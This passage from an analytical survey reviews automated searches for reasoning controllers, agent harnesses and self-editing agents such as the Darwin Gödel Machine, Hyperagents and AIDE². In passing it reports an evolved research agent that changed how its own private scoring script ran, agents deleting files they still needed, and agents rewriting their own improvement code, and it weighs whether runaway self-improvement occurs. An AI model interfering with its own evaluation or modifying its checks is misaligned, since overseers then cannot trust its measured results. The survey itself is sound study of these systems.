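The CMC's vote also favors whichever answer leads early. Branches that agree with the leader run two or three times as fast, so they finish and vote sooner, while abandoned branches never vote. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) explains the ASC formula as the probability that the leader would keep its majority after unlimited further sampling. This assumes the votes so far are a fair sample of the model's answers, which is true in ASC because it runs every branch it draws to the end, but not in the CMC. A CMC confidence of 0.91 is therefore useful for deciding when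 to stop, but it doesn't mean the leader has a 91% chance of keeping its majority.

The quirks don't make the measured results wrong, because the evaluator ran the code with them included, but the results apply only to this exact code. An engineer who rebuilt the controller from its comments, with one update per round and a real priority queue, would get a different, untested controller that would probably use more tokens.

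The comments in a discovered program are best treated as a record of what the explorer was trying to do. The search had no way of correcting them, since a false comment doesn't lower the score. Reading the code is enough to find the errors above, but not to establish how much each one matters. An auditor could test that by replay, without any model calls, by deleting the sorting and checking that the results stay the same, or by removing the second update and counting the extra tokens. Zheng and colleagues do not report such tests. In their summary, they credit the program with a coordinated complexity that would be hard to reach by manual intuition. That seems generous, since one of the mechanisms they describe does nothing and another may often follow a fixed schedule.

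### Accuracy on the contests kept for testing

Zheng and colleagues tested the winner on two contests that the search had not used, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025. The table gives the average accuracy across both in per cent, with the average number of tokens per question in brackets.

| Model | SC@64 | ASC | Parallel-Probe | CMC, $\beta = 0.5$ | CMC, $\beta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 23.5 (914k) | 23.5 (617k) | 24.1 (716k) | 21.8 (254k) | 24.6 (481k) |
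| Qwen3-1.7B | 34.3 (1,094k) | 34.3 (594k) | 33.7 (818k) | 38.6 (344k) | 40.6 (646k) |
| Qwen3-4B | 60.1 (1,128k) | 60.2 (333k) | 60.4 (839k) | 59.8 (349k) | 60.5 (649k) |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.8 (1,196k) | 62.8 (486k) | 62.0 (872k) | 61.1 (379k) | 62.7 (711k) |

The published table lists an average of 23.2 for SC@64 and ASC on the smallest model, but the two contest scores, 28.9 and 18.1, average 23.5. ESC is within a tenth of a point of SC@64 in accuracy and uses more tokens than ASC on every model.

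At $\beta = 1$ the CMC beats the best hand-made rule on three of the four models, but only its win on the 1.7B model is large, at 6.3 points, or nearly four of the 60 problems. On the other three models, the two differ by less than a third of a problem. That is far too small to show which is better, even before allowing for the luck involved in picking a winner on a small test.

The CMC's best result against SC@64 is on HMMT 2025 with the 1.7B model, where it gets 32.1% and SC@64 gets 24.2%. Both draw on the same stored branches, and the CMC can't change what any branch concludes, so it can only beat the full vote by counting a better selection of them. Counting fewer branches is not enough by itself, since ASC counts a random selection and also gets 24.2%. The likeliest reason for the CMC's gain is its bias towards branches that finish early, if those branches are right more often than longer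 ones. The same bias could also explain why the CMC does worse than the full vote on AIME 2025 with the 4B model, at 74.4% against 76.6%. This remains a guess, because Zheng and colleagues did not test the controller with individual mechanisms removed.

Scores on the search set, AIME 2024, poorly predicted which models would benefit on AIME 2025. With the 8B model, the CMC at $\beta = 1$ scored 5.4 points higher than SC@64 on AIME 2024 but 0.9 points lower on AIME 2025. With the 1.7B model, it scored 2.1 points lower on AIME 2024 but 4.6 points higher on AIME 2025.

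### The 69.5% saving

AutoTTS's headline result is that at $\beta = 0.5$ its controller uses 69.5% fewer tokens than SC@64 with about the same average accuracy (45.3% against 45.2%). The arithmetic is right, but the averages are close only because a 4.3-point gain on the 1.7B model offsets losses on the other three models, including a 1.7-point loss on the 8B model.

SC@64 is also an easy rule to beat on token use, since ASC already cuts its tokens by about half without losing accuracy. The CMC at $\beta = 0.5$ uses about 35% fewer tokens than ASC, with the same average accuracy.

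Model size makes a big difference here too. The CMC is clearly better than ASC with the two small models. On the 1.7B model, it is 4.3 points more accurate and uses 42% fewer tokens. With the 4B model, ASC is slightly more accurate than the CMC at $\beta = 0.5$ and uses slightly fewer tokens. With the 8B model, ASC matches the accuracy of the CMC at $\beta = 1$ and uses about a third fewer tokens. This is probably because a stronger model's answers agree more often, so ASC can stop after a few branches and there are fewer unnecessary tokens left to cut.

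One of these comparisons depends on a figure that differs between two papers. In *Parallel-Probe*, Zheng and colleagues report that ASC used about 406,000 tokens a question with the 4B model on the same two contests. The AutoTTS paper gives 333,000, although nearly all its other figures for the hand-made rules match those in *Parallel-Probe*. With the earlier figure, the CMC at $\beta = 0.5$ would use 14% fewer tokens than ASC on that model, instead of 5% more.

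ASC also takes longer to answer, as described earlier. With the 4B model in *Parallel-Probe*, it generated 11 times as many tokens in sequence as SC@64. The CMC should be much faster because it runs its branches in parallel, although Zheng and colleagues report only its total tokens. On a larger model, someone who pays by the token and can wait has little reason to prefer the CMC to ASC, but someone who needs an answer quickly may have good reason to.

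### Ablations and transfer

The previous section compared the full search with searches that lacked $\beta$ or the execution traces, using averages that include the search set. Leaving the search set out makes the comparison with the hand-made rules easier:

| Rule | Accuracy on the two test contests | Tokens per question | Cost of the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full AutoTTS, $\beta = 1$ | 47.1% | 622k | $39.90 |
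| Search without traces | 45.4% | 885k | $30.90 |
| Search without $\beta$ | 43.2% | 99k | $46.40 |
| SC@64 | 45.2% | 1,083k | none |
| ASC | 45.2% | 507k | none |

Without traces, the search would have been a failure, because the controller it produced was about as accurate as ASC but used many more tokens. Adding traces raised the cost of the search by $9, which seems well worth it. The controller found without $\beta$ looks better here than in the original comparison. It scores two points lower than the full vote but uses less than a tenth of the tokens, and some users would accept that trade. However, each AutoTTS row comes from a single search, and nobody has reported how much the results vary when the search is repeated.

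Zheng and colleagues also tested the CMC outside the setting where they found it. One test kept HMMT 2025 but replaced Qwen3 with an 8B Meta Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its own reasoning model. The other kept Qwen3-1.7B but replaced the maths problems with GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

| Rule | Llama-based model, HMMT 2025 | Qwen3-1.7B, GPQA-Diamond |
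|---|---|---|
| SC@64 | 26.7% (986k) | 41.3% (510k) |
| ASC | 26.5% (583k) | 41.0% (186k) |
| CMC, $\beta = 0.5$ | 26.3% (279k) | 41.6% (151k) |
| CMC, $\beta = 1$ | 27.2% (534k) | 41.6% (270k) |

The differences in accuracy are too small to mean anything, but at $\beta = 0.5$ the CMC uses 52% fewer tokens than ASC in the first test and 19% fewer in the second. These savings are decent evidence that the controller works beyond Qwen3 and the AIME. However, each test changed only one thing, and the science test used the model on which the CMC had already done best. The large gain in accuracy on that model did not carry over to science questions.

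### What $39.90 pays for

The $39.90 and 160 minutes for a discovery run don't include generating the stored reasoning, which Zheng and colleagues describe as a one-off expense. They note in *Parallel-Probe* that all the computation of running the models happens in this phase.

The published token counts imply that storing 128 branches for each of the 30 search problems takes about 230 million tokens across the four models, and that the two test contests take another 520 million. AutoTTS may not have had to generate much of this again, because the matching figures suggest that it reused the pool from *Parallel-Probe*, but a team starting from nothing would. At $\beta = 0.5$ the CMC saves about 750,000 tokens a question compared with SC@64, so it would save as many tokens as the search set used after roughly 300 questions of this difficulty. Compared with ASC, it would take about 1,300 questions.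 A service that answers hard questions all day would soon reach either number, but a small research project might never do so.

The figure also leaves out the people who designed the environment and wrote the long prompt, as well as any earlier searches that failed.

### Follow-up work

Two later papers build on AutoTTS. Tong Zheng, its first author, is a lead author of both, so neither is an independent replication.

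PersonTTS, the successor in which users set limits on accuracy, waiting time and cost, includes AutoTTS among its baselines. Wang and colleagues drew up 20 sets of requirements for each contest and measured how often each rule met all three limits at once. These are the results on problems kept out of the search:

| Rule | AIME 2026 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| ASC | 0.0% | 5.0% |
| Parallel-Probe with revision | 9.4% | 11.5% |
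| AutoTTS, $\beta = 0.5$ | 16.0% | 3.2% |
| AutoTTS, $\beta = 1$ | 35.5% | 0.2% |
| PersonTTS, separate search for each user | 79.2% | 69.2% |

PersonTTS's large lead is partly due to the test's design, since its explorer searched for a controller to fit each set of limits, while AutoTTS was not optimized for them. The ranking of the older rules is more informative. AutoTTS at $\beta = 1$ is the best of them on the AIME and the worst on HMMT. A rule scores nothing if it narrowly misses a limit, and waiting time is measured on the slowest question, so a controller that regularly runs slightly over can score close to zero. The published scores show that a controller with a good average trade-off between accuracy and tokens can still fail to meet a particular user's requirements, though they don't show which limit AutoTTS broke.

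Wang and colleagues also tested controllers found on one contest, unchanged, on the other. Controllers found on AIME met the requirements on HMMT 2025 in 25.1% of runs, compared with 77.3% for PersonTTS controllers searched for on HMMT problems. In the other direction, the figures were 43.0% and 83.9%. A discovered controller that fits tight limits on one kind of problem may therefore need a new search for the next kind, though searches have become cheaper. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the explorer, five rounds for one AIME user cost $10.30 on average, or $7.40 when the explorer could start from the controllers and lessons of earlier searches. The saving from reuse depends on a library of 100 earlier searches per contest, which would have cost about $1,000 at $10.30 each.

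The other paper, *Dream-RSI* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), applies replay to the search process itself. A long program search produces a tree of scored attempts, and a policy decides which attempts to develop further, how many to run at once and when to stop. The system records the tree from a live search, has an agent rewrite the policy, and scores each new version by replaying it on the recorded trees. The best version then runs the next live search, which adds another recorded tree.

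They compared this with an otherwise identical system whose policy never changed, on four tasks that involved writing fast code for graphics chips. On two tasks, the changing policy reached similar speeds with 1.8 and 2.4 times fewer attempts. On the other two, it produced code that ran 1.4 and 2.1 times as fast for a similar number of attempts. The method has the same limitation as AutoTTS, because replay can only return attempts that the system has already made. The selection step guarantees that the new policy scores at least as well as the old one on past trees, but the new policy may still do worse in a live search.

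## Searching over whole agents

The AutoTTS controller decides how long a model reasons, but it can't change a word of what the model writes. A search over harnesses can, because it edits the prompts, tools, memory and checks around the model. Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, look for the harness $H$ that maximises

$$J(H) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau \mid H, M, x}\,[\,s(\tau, x)\,]$$

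Here $M$ is a frozen model, $x$ is a task, $\tau$ is the full record of what $M$ does on that task inside the harness $H$, and $s$ is the score. This is the objective $J$ again with one more source of randomness, because running the same harness on the same task produces a different $\tau$ each time.

Changing the harness can greatly improve an agent's score. On TerminalBench-2, a set of 89 long tasks that an agent carries out on a command line, Claude Haiku 4.5 solves 13.9% in one published harness and 35.5% in another. But scoring candidates takes a lot of compute, because replay can't show what a model would write in a new harness, so each candidate has to run live. The searches in this section try between 25 and 200 candidates per run, while AlphaEvolve draws thousands of samples.

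### ADAS: writing agents into an archive

*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) named the field ADAS and presented an early method for writing whole agents in code. Its explorer, called a meta-agent, starts with a framework of under 100 lines that can call a model and format prompts. The meta-agent writes one function, `forward`, which takes a task, can call the model in any arrangement, and returns an answer.

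In each round, the explorer reads every agent in the archive with its score, describes a new idea in words, turns it into code, and reviews the design twice to make sure it is new. The evaluator then runs the agent on validation questions. If the code crashes, the explorer can try to repair it up to five times. The agent then joins the archive, even if it scored badly. The method has no rule for choosing a parent, since the prompt contains the whole archive and the explorer can build on any agent in it. The explorer, the framework and the models stay fixed.

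When GPT-4 designed agents that ran on GPT-3.5, the best design scored 53.4% on a multilingual maths test. The best of seven hand-made designs scored 39.0%, and a search over prompts alone reached 30.6%. On hard science questions the gain was only three points, about the size of the error bars. Hu and colleagues suggest that a better design can correct a model's mistakes but can't supply knowledge it lacks. Agents found on the maths test also did well on other maths problems, scoring 69.5% against 43.6% on one set of school problems. On general knowledge, three transferred agents scored 62.4%, 67.0% and 64.8%, while a simple majority vote scored 65.9%.

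These models are old, so the procedure now matters more than the scores. The archive seemed useful on visual puzzles, where the best agent combined ideas from rounds 5, 11 and 12 that had not scored well when they first appeared. But the explorer was given only code and scores. Hu and colleagues listed reading the agents' logs as future work.

### Meta-Harness: full logs for the explorer

Meta-Harness does this. Its explorer, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, works in a folder that holds the source code, scores and execution traces of every earlier candidate. One evaluation can produce 10 million tokens of logs, far too many for a prompt, so the explorer searches them with standard command-line tools. In the run where Lee and colleagues counted, it opened a median of 82 files per round, including about as many traces as source files.

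The explorer can rewrite the whole harness, a single Python file, while the model inside it and the outer loop stay fixed. Again, the search has no rule for choosing parents, so the explorer decides what to read and whether to patch an old harness or write a new one. If accuracy and prompt length both matter, the search keeps every candidate that no other candidate beats on both.

To find out how much the logs help, Lee and colleagues ran the search with less information on a text classification task, in which a model sees labelled examples one at a time and has to make use of them later. These are accuracies on the search set:

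| What the explorer can read | Median candidate | Best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Code and scores | 34.6% | 41.3% |
| Code, scores and summaries written by a model | 34.9% | 38.7% |
| Code, scores and full traces | 50.0% | 56.7% |

The median candidate found with traces beat the best candidate found without them. Summaries did not make up for missing traces, presumably because whoever writes a summary has to guess which details will matter later.

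The chosen harness scored 48.6% on held-out questions, compared with 40.9% for the best hand-made one, and put less than a quarter as much text in the prompt. Accuracy rose from 29% to 45% at predicting criminal charges and from 78% to 87% at matching symptoms to diseases, but fell from 16% to 14% on a chemistry task. On nine other datasets that the search had not used, the chosen harness averaged 73.1%, compared with 70.2% for the hand-made one.

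The log of a search on TerminalBench-2 illustrates how the explorer uses traces. Its first two candidates each fixed a different suspected bug, but both also added a prompt telling the agent to clean up after itself. They scored 5.6 and 6.7 points below the starting harness. The explorer concluded that the shared prompt was making agents delete files they still needed. Its third candidate kept the bug fixes without the prompt and scored only 1.1 points below the starting harness. After three more failures, the explorer left the existing logic alone and added only a shell command that lists the machine's files, programming languages and memory before the model's first turn. This was the best candidate of the run.

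With Opus 4.6, the resulting harness solved 76.4% of the tasks, compared with 74.7% for the hand-made harness it was developed from. The difference is one or two tasks, and the search used the same 89 tasks as the final evaluation. Lee and colleagues say this is normal practice for the benchmark. They checked the code for strings copied from particular tasks, which would catch memorised answers but not a harness that was selected because it scored well by chance.

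Their maths experiment is better evidence. They searched for a harness that looks up similar solved problems, using one small model, then tested the best one on 200 new olympiad problems with that model and four others. It raised all five models' scores, by 4.7 points on average. Ordinary keyword search gives most of this gain, though, and the discovered harness beats it by only 1.3 points.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine: an agent that edits itself

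In ADAS and Meta-Harness, the explorer does not change during the search. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed a more ambitious design, the Gödel machine, which rewrites any part of its own code once it has proved that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice for real software. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proof with a test on coding benchmarks in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. Their agent solves programming tasks, and since its harness is also a program, the agent can edit that too. They assume that an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at improving itself.

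The starting agent is deliberately crude. It has a frozen model and two tools, one that runs shell commands and one that can view or replace whole files. Each round goes as follows:

1. The search picks a parent from the archive. The odds rise with the parent's score and fall with the number of working children it already has, and no agent's odds are ever zero.
2. A model reads the parent's test logs and proposes one new feature.
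3. The parent adds the feature to a copy of its own code.
4. The evaluator tests the child on 10 tasks, and on more if it does well. A child that can no longer edit code goes in the bin, and any other joins the archive.

The parent rule and the archive are outside the agent's reach, as are the model's weights and the benchmarks.

In 2025, 80 rounds of search, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet editing the agents, raised the score on SWE-bench, a set of repair tasks from real Python projects, from 20.0% to 50.0%. The run took about two weeks. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search, but from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark, so nearly a third of the apparent gain disappeared on the wider set. The SWE-bench figure has not been corrected in this way, because it comes from tasks used in the search.

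Other tests still suggest that much of the SWE-bench gain is real. Zhang and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 59.5% in the final harness, compared with 19.0% in the starting one. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost as much as the agent evolved on Polyglot itself. The agent evolved on Polyglot improved only slightly on SWE-bench, from 20.0% to 24.5%.

The agent discovered sensible engineering techniques. It learned to view a file by line numbers, to replace a passage instead of the whole file, and to make several attempts and have a model pick the best. Twice, an ancestor of the winning agent scored lower than its parent, so a search that kept only the current best would have dropped it.

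A low-scoring agent can evidently have good descendants. A later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, builds on this by guiding its search with a measure of an agent's whole line of descent, not just the agent's own score, according to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026).

### Hyperagents: rewriting the part that improves

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a model reads the logs and proposes a feature. This step is hand-written for coding, and the machine can't change it. The machine's main assumption is that an agent that gets better at its tasks also gets better at editing its own code. That assumption fails in other fields, since getting better at writing poetry, for example, doesn't make an agent better at editing code.

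In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) therefore put two agents into one editable program. A task agent does the work, and a meta-agent rewrites the program, including the meta-agent's own code. The model, the tasks and the scoring stay fixed. In the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents is also fixed, and it again favours agents with high scores and few working children.

The hyperagent system did about as well as the Darwin Gödel Machine on Polyglot. It also learned to predict whether conferences would accept research papers, with 71% accuracy on held-out papers, and to design reward functions for training a simulated robot. A version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that people had customised for these two fields scored somewhat lower, with 59% on the papers, but the differences were not statistically significant. The advantage of hyperagents is that they didn't need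 people to customise them for each field.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the meta-agent by itself. They moved programs evolved on tasks involving papers and robots to a new field, grading solutions to olympiad maths problems. Then they froze the meta-agent, let it produce 50 new task agents, and measured how much the best one improved on the starting task agent, a gain they call imp@50.

| Task agent | Meta-agent | imp@50 |
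|---|---|---|
| Initial | Initial | 0.00 |
| Evolved | Initial | 0.10 |
| Initial | Evolved | 0.62 |
| Evolved | Evolved | 0.63 |

Nearly all the benefit comes from the evolved meta-agent, so the search had improved the part that makes improvements. However, the initial meta-agent was very weak. The initial task agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, and in a typical run the initial meta-agent failed to fix this in 50 attempts. The evolved meta-agents had gained, among other things, a score tracker and a file of notes on earlier attempts. Meta-Harness supplies much of that history from the start.

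The head start also shrank over time. When the whole system could keep modifying itself for 200 rounds, it scored 0.64 starting from the evolved programs and 0.61 starting from the initial one, but the difference was not significant. Zhang and colleagues say their results don't establish self-accelerating improvement.

### AIDE²: eight days of rewriting a research agent

The most thorough test so far started from much stronger agents. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system built at Weco AI that rewrites a research agent. A research agent is a program that is given some code and a measurable goal, and tries to improve the code by running experiments.

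In the inner loop, the research agent $a$ works on a task $t$. It writes one solution after another, each based on the earlier solutions and their public scores:

$$x_i = a\big(x_{<i},\ r_t^{\text{pub}}(x_{<i})\big)$$

It stops when it has spent a fixed number of dollars, which must cover both its tokens and the cost of running its solutions. Then it chooses one solution $\hat{x}_t$ to hand in. The evaluator scores that solution on private data, and the agent's grade is the average over all $T$ tasks:

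$$g(a) = \frac{r_1^{\text{priv}}(\hat{x}_1) + \dots + r_T^{\text{priv}}(\hat{x}_T)}{T}$$

The outer loop has the same form one level up. An outer agent reads the earlier research agents and their grades, and writes a new one:

$$a_k = a^{\text{out}}\big(a_{<k},\ g(a_{<k})\big)$$

The parent is always the agent with the highest grade so far, so a rewrite becomes the next parent only if it beats the current best. This rule is greedier than the Darwin Gödel Machine's.

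Because the budget is fixed, an agent can't raise its grade simply by running more experiments, so a higher grade means better results for the same money. It also can't tune its solutions to its score on the private data, because it never sees that score.

The first research agent, AIDE₀, was a stripped-down version of an older Weco product and always worked on its highest-scoring solution. The outer agent was Weco's production agent, which people had developed over two years and which was also the human-tuned baseline. The outer agent ran on Claude Opus 4.7, and the research agents ran on the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash because testing a rewrite costs far more than writing it. The tasks covered training machine-learning models, solving contest-style optimisation problems, and improving other agents' harnesses.

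The main run lasted eight days without human intervention. The search accepted seven of 99 proposed rewrites, the last at step 85. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for the human-tuned agent on the same tasks. Two more runs accepted two and four rewrites.

The private grade was useful because it rejected some rewrites that had beaten the current best on the public scores. Across the three runs, these made up about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade. But the private grade is also noisy. The seven accepted steps added 0.011 each on average, and Srikanth and colleagues treat differences of 0.004 to 0.007 as noise, so one or two of the seven may have been luck. A lucky grade does lasting harm in this design because the outer agent edits the overrated agent's code next, and later rewrites have to beat its inflated score.

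### What changed in the research agent

The final agent, AIDE₈₅, differs from AIDE₀ in three main ways.

The agent now assigns each solution to one of five strategies, such as "conservative" or "aggressive rewrite", instead of working only on its best solution. It usually picks the next strategy by a rule that balances good past results against how little it has used that strategy, then extends that strategy's best solution. Every fifth step, it takes the best solution overall and continues it under a different strategy. This moves the search off a plateau without abandoning a strong solution. The outer loop that discovered this method kept using the old greedy rule of working only on the best solution.

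AIDE₀ put the full history of its attempts into each drafting or improvement prompt, so the prompts grew until some runs hit the model's limit and stopped. AIDE₈₅ instead uses a brief summary, and adds recurring error messages only when at least 15% of its solutions have bugs. By the end of a run, its prompts were 7 times shorter than those of AIDE₀ on one benchmark and about 50 times shorter on two others. Shorter prompts cost less, so AIDE₈₅ can run more experiments on a fixed budget.

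The remaining changes were meant to make the agent more robust, with mixed success. One rule penalises solutions whose scores look too good, but it never changes their ranking, so it has no effect, like the sorting step in the CMC. AIDE₈₅ also contains code that stops one task's private scoring script from failing on every test case when a single case fails. Srikanth and colleagues count this as a repair, which seems fair. But it also means that a research agent could affect how its own private scoring ran, and some of the rise in the grade may come from this fix rather than from better research.

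### Results on outside benchmarks

Four external benchmarks avoid that problem because they were not used in the search. The table gives average scores with one standard error. AIDE₄₇ is the best agent from the first half of the run.

| Benchmark | AIDE₀ | AIDE₄₇ | AIDE₈₅ | Human-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench, optimisation contests | 1536 ± 33 | 1713 ± 26 | 1790 ± 9 | 1511 ± 35 |
| MLE-Bench, machine-learning contests | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
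| FML-Bench, research code | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |
| WeatherBench 2, weather model | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

AIDE₈₅ clearly beats its starting point on all four, which is good evidence that the search found generally useful changes. Its results against the human-tuned agent are more mixed. The two are level on FML-Bench and only about one standard error apart on MLE-Bench. AIDE₈₅ wins easily on ALE-Bench, but the human-tuned agent does no better than AIDE₀ there, so the two years of human work evidently went into other things.

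The weather result looks the most dramatic but rests on the least data, a single task with three runs per agent. Both evolved agents found the same kind of change to the weather model's numerical methods in all three runs, while the other two agents each found something comparable in at most one. The evolved agents were therefore much more reliable on a kind of problem that the search had not included.

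Most of the progress on these benchmarks came in the first half of the search. AIDE₈₅ clearly outperforms AIDE₄₇ only on ALE-Bench, although the search accepted two more rewrites between the two.

The harness also worked with other models. On ALE-Bench, at $20 a run, Gemini 3 Flash inside AIDE₈₅ scored 1858, while the much more expensive Claude Fable 5 inside AIDE₀ scored 1796. On MLE-Bench, however, Fable 5 did about equally well in both harnesses. Perhaps a strong model can make up for a poor harness on some tasks.

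### Does a better agent make a better improver?

The word "recursive" in the paper's title is too strong for what happened in the eight-day run. Each accepted rewrite became the code that the outer agent edited next, but the outer agent was Weco's human-tuned agent throughout. As in Meta-Harness, a fixed improver made something else better, in this case seven times. Recursive improvement in the stronger sense would require the improved agents to be better at improving agents.

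Srikanth and colleagues tested this directly in what they call an ignition test. They put AIDE₄₇ in the outer loop and compared it with the human-tuned agent in the same role. Both started by editing AIDE₄₇, and each did three runs of 50 steps. The final grades averaged 0.780 with AIDE₄₇ in the outer loop and 0.782 with the human-tuned agent.

AIDE₄₇ did get there sooner, after about 20 steps instead of 40. All these runs ended close to the main run's 0.778, so the tasks may have a ceiling near that level for Gemini 3 Flash. If so, speed would be the better measure. But three runs each are too few to tell, and Srikanth and colleagues call the test inconclusive. They say a proper answer would require more runs and a full set of outside benchmarks for each final agent, which would be prohibitively expensive.

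Results from the two self-editing systems were more positive. When Zhang and colleagues had the initial Darwin Gödel Machine agent do all the editing, progress soon levelled off. Hyperagents with a frozen meta-agent typically scored zero on paper review, compared with 71% for the full system.

One explanation consistent with all these results is that improving the improver helps mainly when it starts out bad. The first Darwin Gödel Machine agent had to replace a whole file to change one line, and the first hyperagent couldn't fix an output format, so both had obvious room to improve. The human-tuned agent already had good tools, and no benefit has yet appeared in its case. A runaway process would need an improver that keeps getting better after it has become good, and none of these experiments has found one.

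### Do earlier designs help at all?

All these searches keep a record of earlier agents on the assumption that the explorer learns from it. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (El, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2025) tests this assumption for the ADAS method by changing what the explorer reads. The explorer saw every earlier design, as in ADAS, only the seven hand-made agents it started with, or the seven best designs so far. Each search produced 30 agents. The table shows how the best agent from each search performed on held-out questions, averaged over three searches.

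| Test | Best hand-made agent | Reads everything | Ignores its own designs | Reads the best seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 64.8 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 73.2 |
| Maths | 38.4 | 41.2 | 51.8 | 53.5 |
| General knowledge | 62.8 | 66.2 | 67.8 | 65.8 |
| Science | 30.0 | 29.7 | 31.3 | 28.5 |
| Average | 49.0 | 52.2 | 55.9 | 55.2 |

An explorer that read all of its earlier designs did worse than one that ignored them. El and colleagues recommend reading only the best seven, which came out slightly ahead on the search set. That lead disappeared on the held-out questions, so these figures give no good reason to think that the explorer learned anything from its own designs.

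The experiments used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and newer models may make better use of a long history, though Lee and colleagues found something similar with Opus 4.6. As a control, they had it write each harness without any history of earlier attempts. The best of these scored 44.2% on the text classification search set. With the same number of evaluations, OpenEvolve, which builds on earlier programs, reached 43.3%, and the selection rule from TTT-Discover reached 45.6%. Only Meta-Harness, at 56.7%, was clearly better than starting afresh each time.

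A short search seems to benefit a lot from a record of why old designs failed, but little from a record of only the designs and their scores. AlphaEvolve benefited from building on earlier programs without full traces, but it made thousands of attempts, so small gains could accumulate.

### Thirty agents that solve the same questions

A search produces dozens of agents, and people normally use one. If the others were good at different questions, a program could send each question to the agent most likely to get it right. El and colleagues measured how far the agents' successes overlap. When each answer is simply right or wrong, their measure comes to

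$$\text{similarity}(A,B) = \frac{n_{AB}}{\sqrt{n_A\, n_B}}$$

where $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of questions that agents $A$ and $B$ get right, and $n_{AB}$ is the number that both get right. Suppose that each gets 60 out of 100. If their successes were unrelated, they would share about 36, for a similarity of 0.60. If they share 54, it is 0.90.

The agents were fairly similar, and more so when the explorer read the best seven designs than when it ignored its own earlier ones. Copying from the best designs keeps quality up but narrows the range. The agents were least alike when the explorer read every design, but this doesn't show that the search was better, because the measure makes agents that often fail look different from the rest.

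They also report that, for about 95% of the questions, at least one of the 90 agents from three searches found the right answer, while the best single agent averaged about 60%. But two of the four tests are multiple choice, and 90 agents guessing at random would produce at least one right answer to nearly every question on those. The maths test is harder to pass by guessing, and the figure there was still between 89% and 95%, so a good way of choosing among agents could be valuable. However, nobody knows in advance which agent to trust on which question, and when agents are similar there is little basis for choosing among them.

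### When a designed agent pays for itself

Designing an agent costs money once, and running it costs money on every question. El and colleagues compared designed and hand-made agents by the cost of each correct answer. Let the search cost $C_0$. The designed agent costs $c_d$ per question and answers a share $p_d$ correctly, and the hand-made agent has $c_h$ and $p_h$. After $n$ questions the designed agent is cheaper per correct answer if

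$$\frac{C_0 + n\,c_d}{n\,p_d} < \frac{c_h}{p_h}, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad n > \frac{C_0}{c_h\,p_d/p_h - c_d}$$

The second form holds only if the denominator is positive. In an invented example, a hand-made agent costs 1 cent per question and answers 60% correctly, and a $20 search finds an agent that costs 1.1 cents and answers 70% correctly. The search pays for itself after 30,000 questions. If the new agent costs 1.2 cents per question, the search never pays for itself, because each correct answer costs more than it did with the hand-made agent.

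The designed agents generally made more model calls and cost more to run than the hand-made ones. The search recovered its cost on only two of the four tests, reading comprehension and general knowledge, and only when the model designing the agents did not use its earlier designs. Even then, it took about 15,000 questions. In every other case, no number of questions would have recovered the cost.

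This way of counting suits tasks where wrong answers are easy to detect and discard. Someone who can't check the answers might pay double for ten more points of accuracy. The result also depends heavily on the fact that ADAS rewards only accuracy. A search with no penalty for extra model calls will tend to add them. When cost is part of the goal, searches can find cheaper programs. The CMC used fewer tokens than a full vote, the chosen Meta-Harness classifier needed a much shorter prompt than the hand-made one, and AIDE² had to find its improvements within a fixed budget.

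## Searching over training methods and research ideas

The searches in the last two sections did not change the model's weights. Here a candidate is a training method or a whole line of research, and scoring it requires an experiment that can take half an hour or half a day on expensive chips. The explorer is usually one or more agents that read papers, write training code, run it and study the logs.

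### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

People may eventually have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Researchers study a small version of this problem called weak-to-strong supervision, in which a strong model learns a task from a weaker model's labels. Many of the labels are wrong, and the aim is for the strong model to do as well as if it had learned from correct ones. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) gave this problem to a team of agents at Anthropic.

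In their main task, a model reads two replies to a user and predicts which one people prefer. The weak model is an old Qwen model with half a billion parameters, and the strong one is a newer Qwen model with four billion. The score is the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{a_{\text{student}} - a_{\text{weak}}}{a_{\text{ceiling}} - a_{\text{weak}}}$$

Here $a_{\text{weak}}$ is the weak model's accuracy, $a_{\text{ceiling}}$ is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels, and $a_{\text{student}}$ is the strong model's accuracy after training with the method under test. Suppose the weak model gets 60% of the questions right and the ceiling is 80%. A method that brings the strong model to 70% has a PGR of 0.5.

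Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for a combined 800 hours over five days, which cost about $18,000. Their best method reached a PGR of 0.97. With the invented accuracies above, these two scores correspond to 64.6% and 79.4%.

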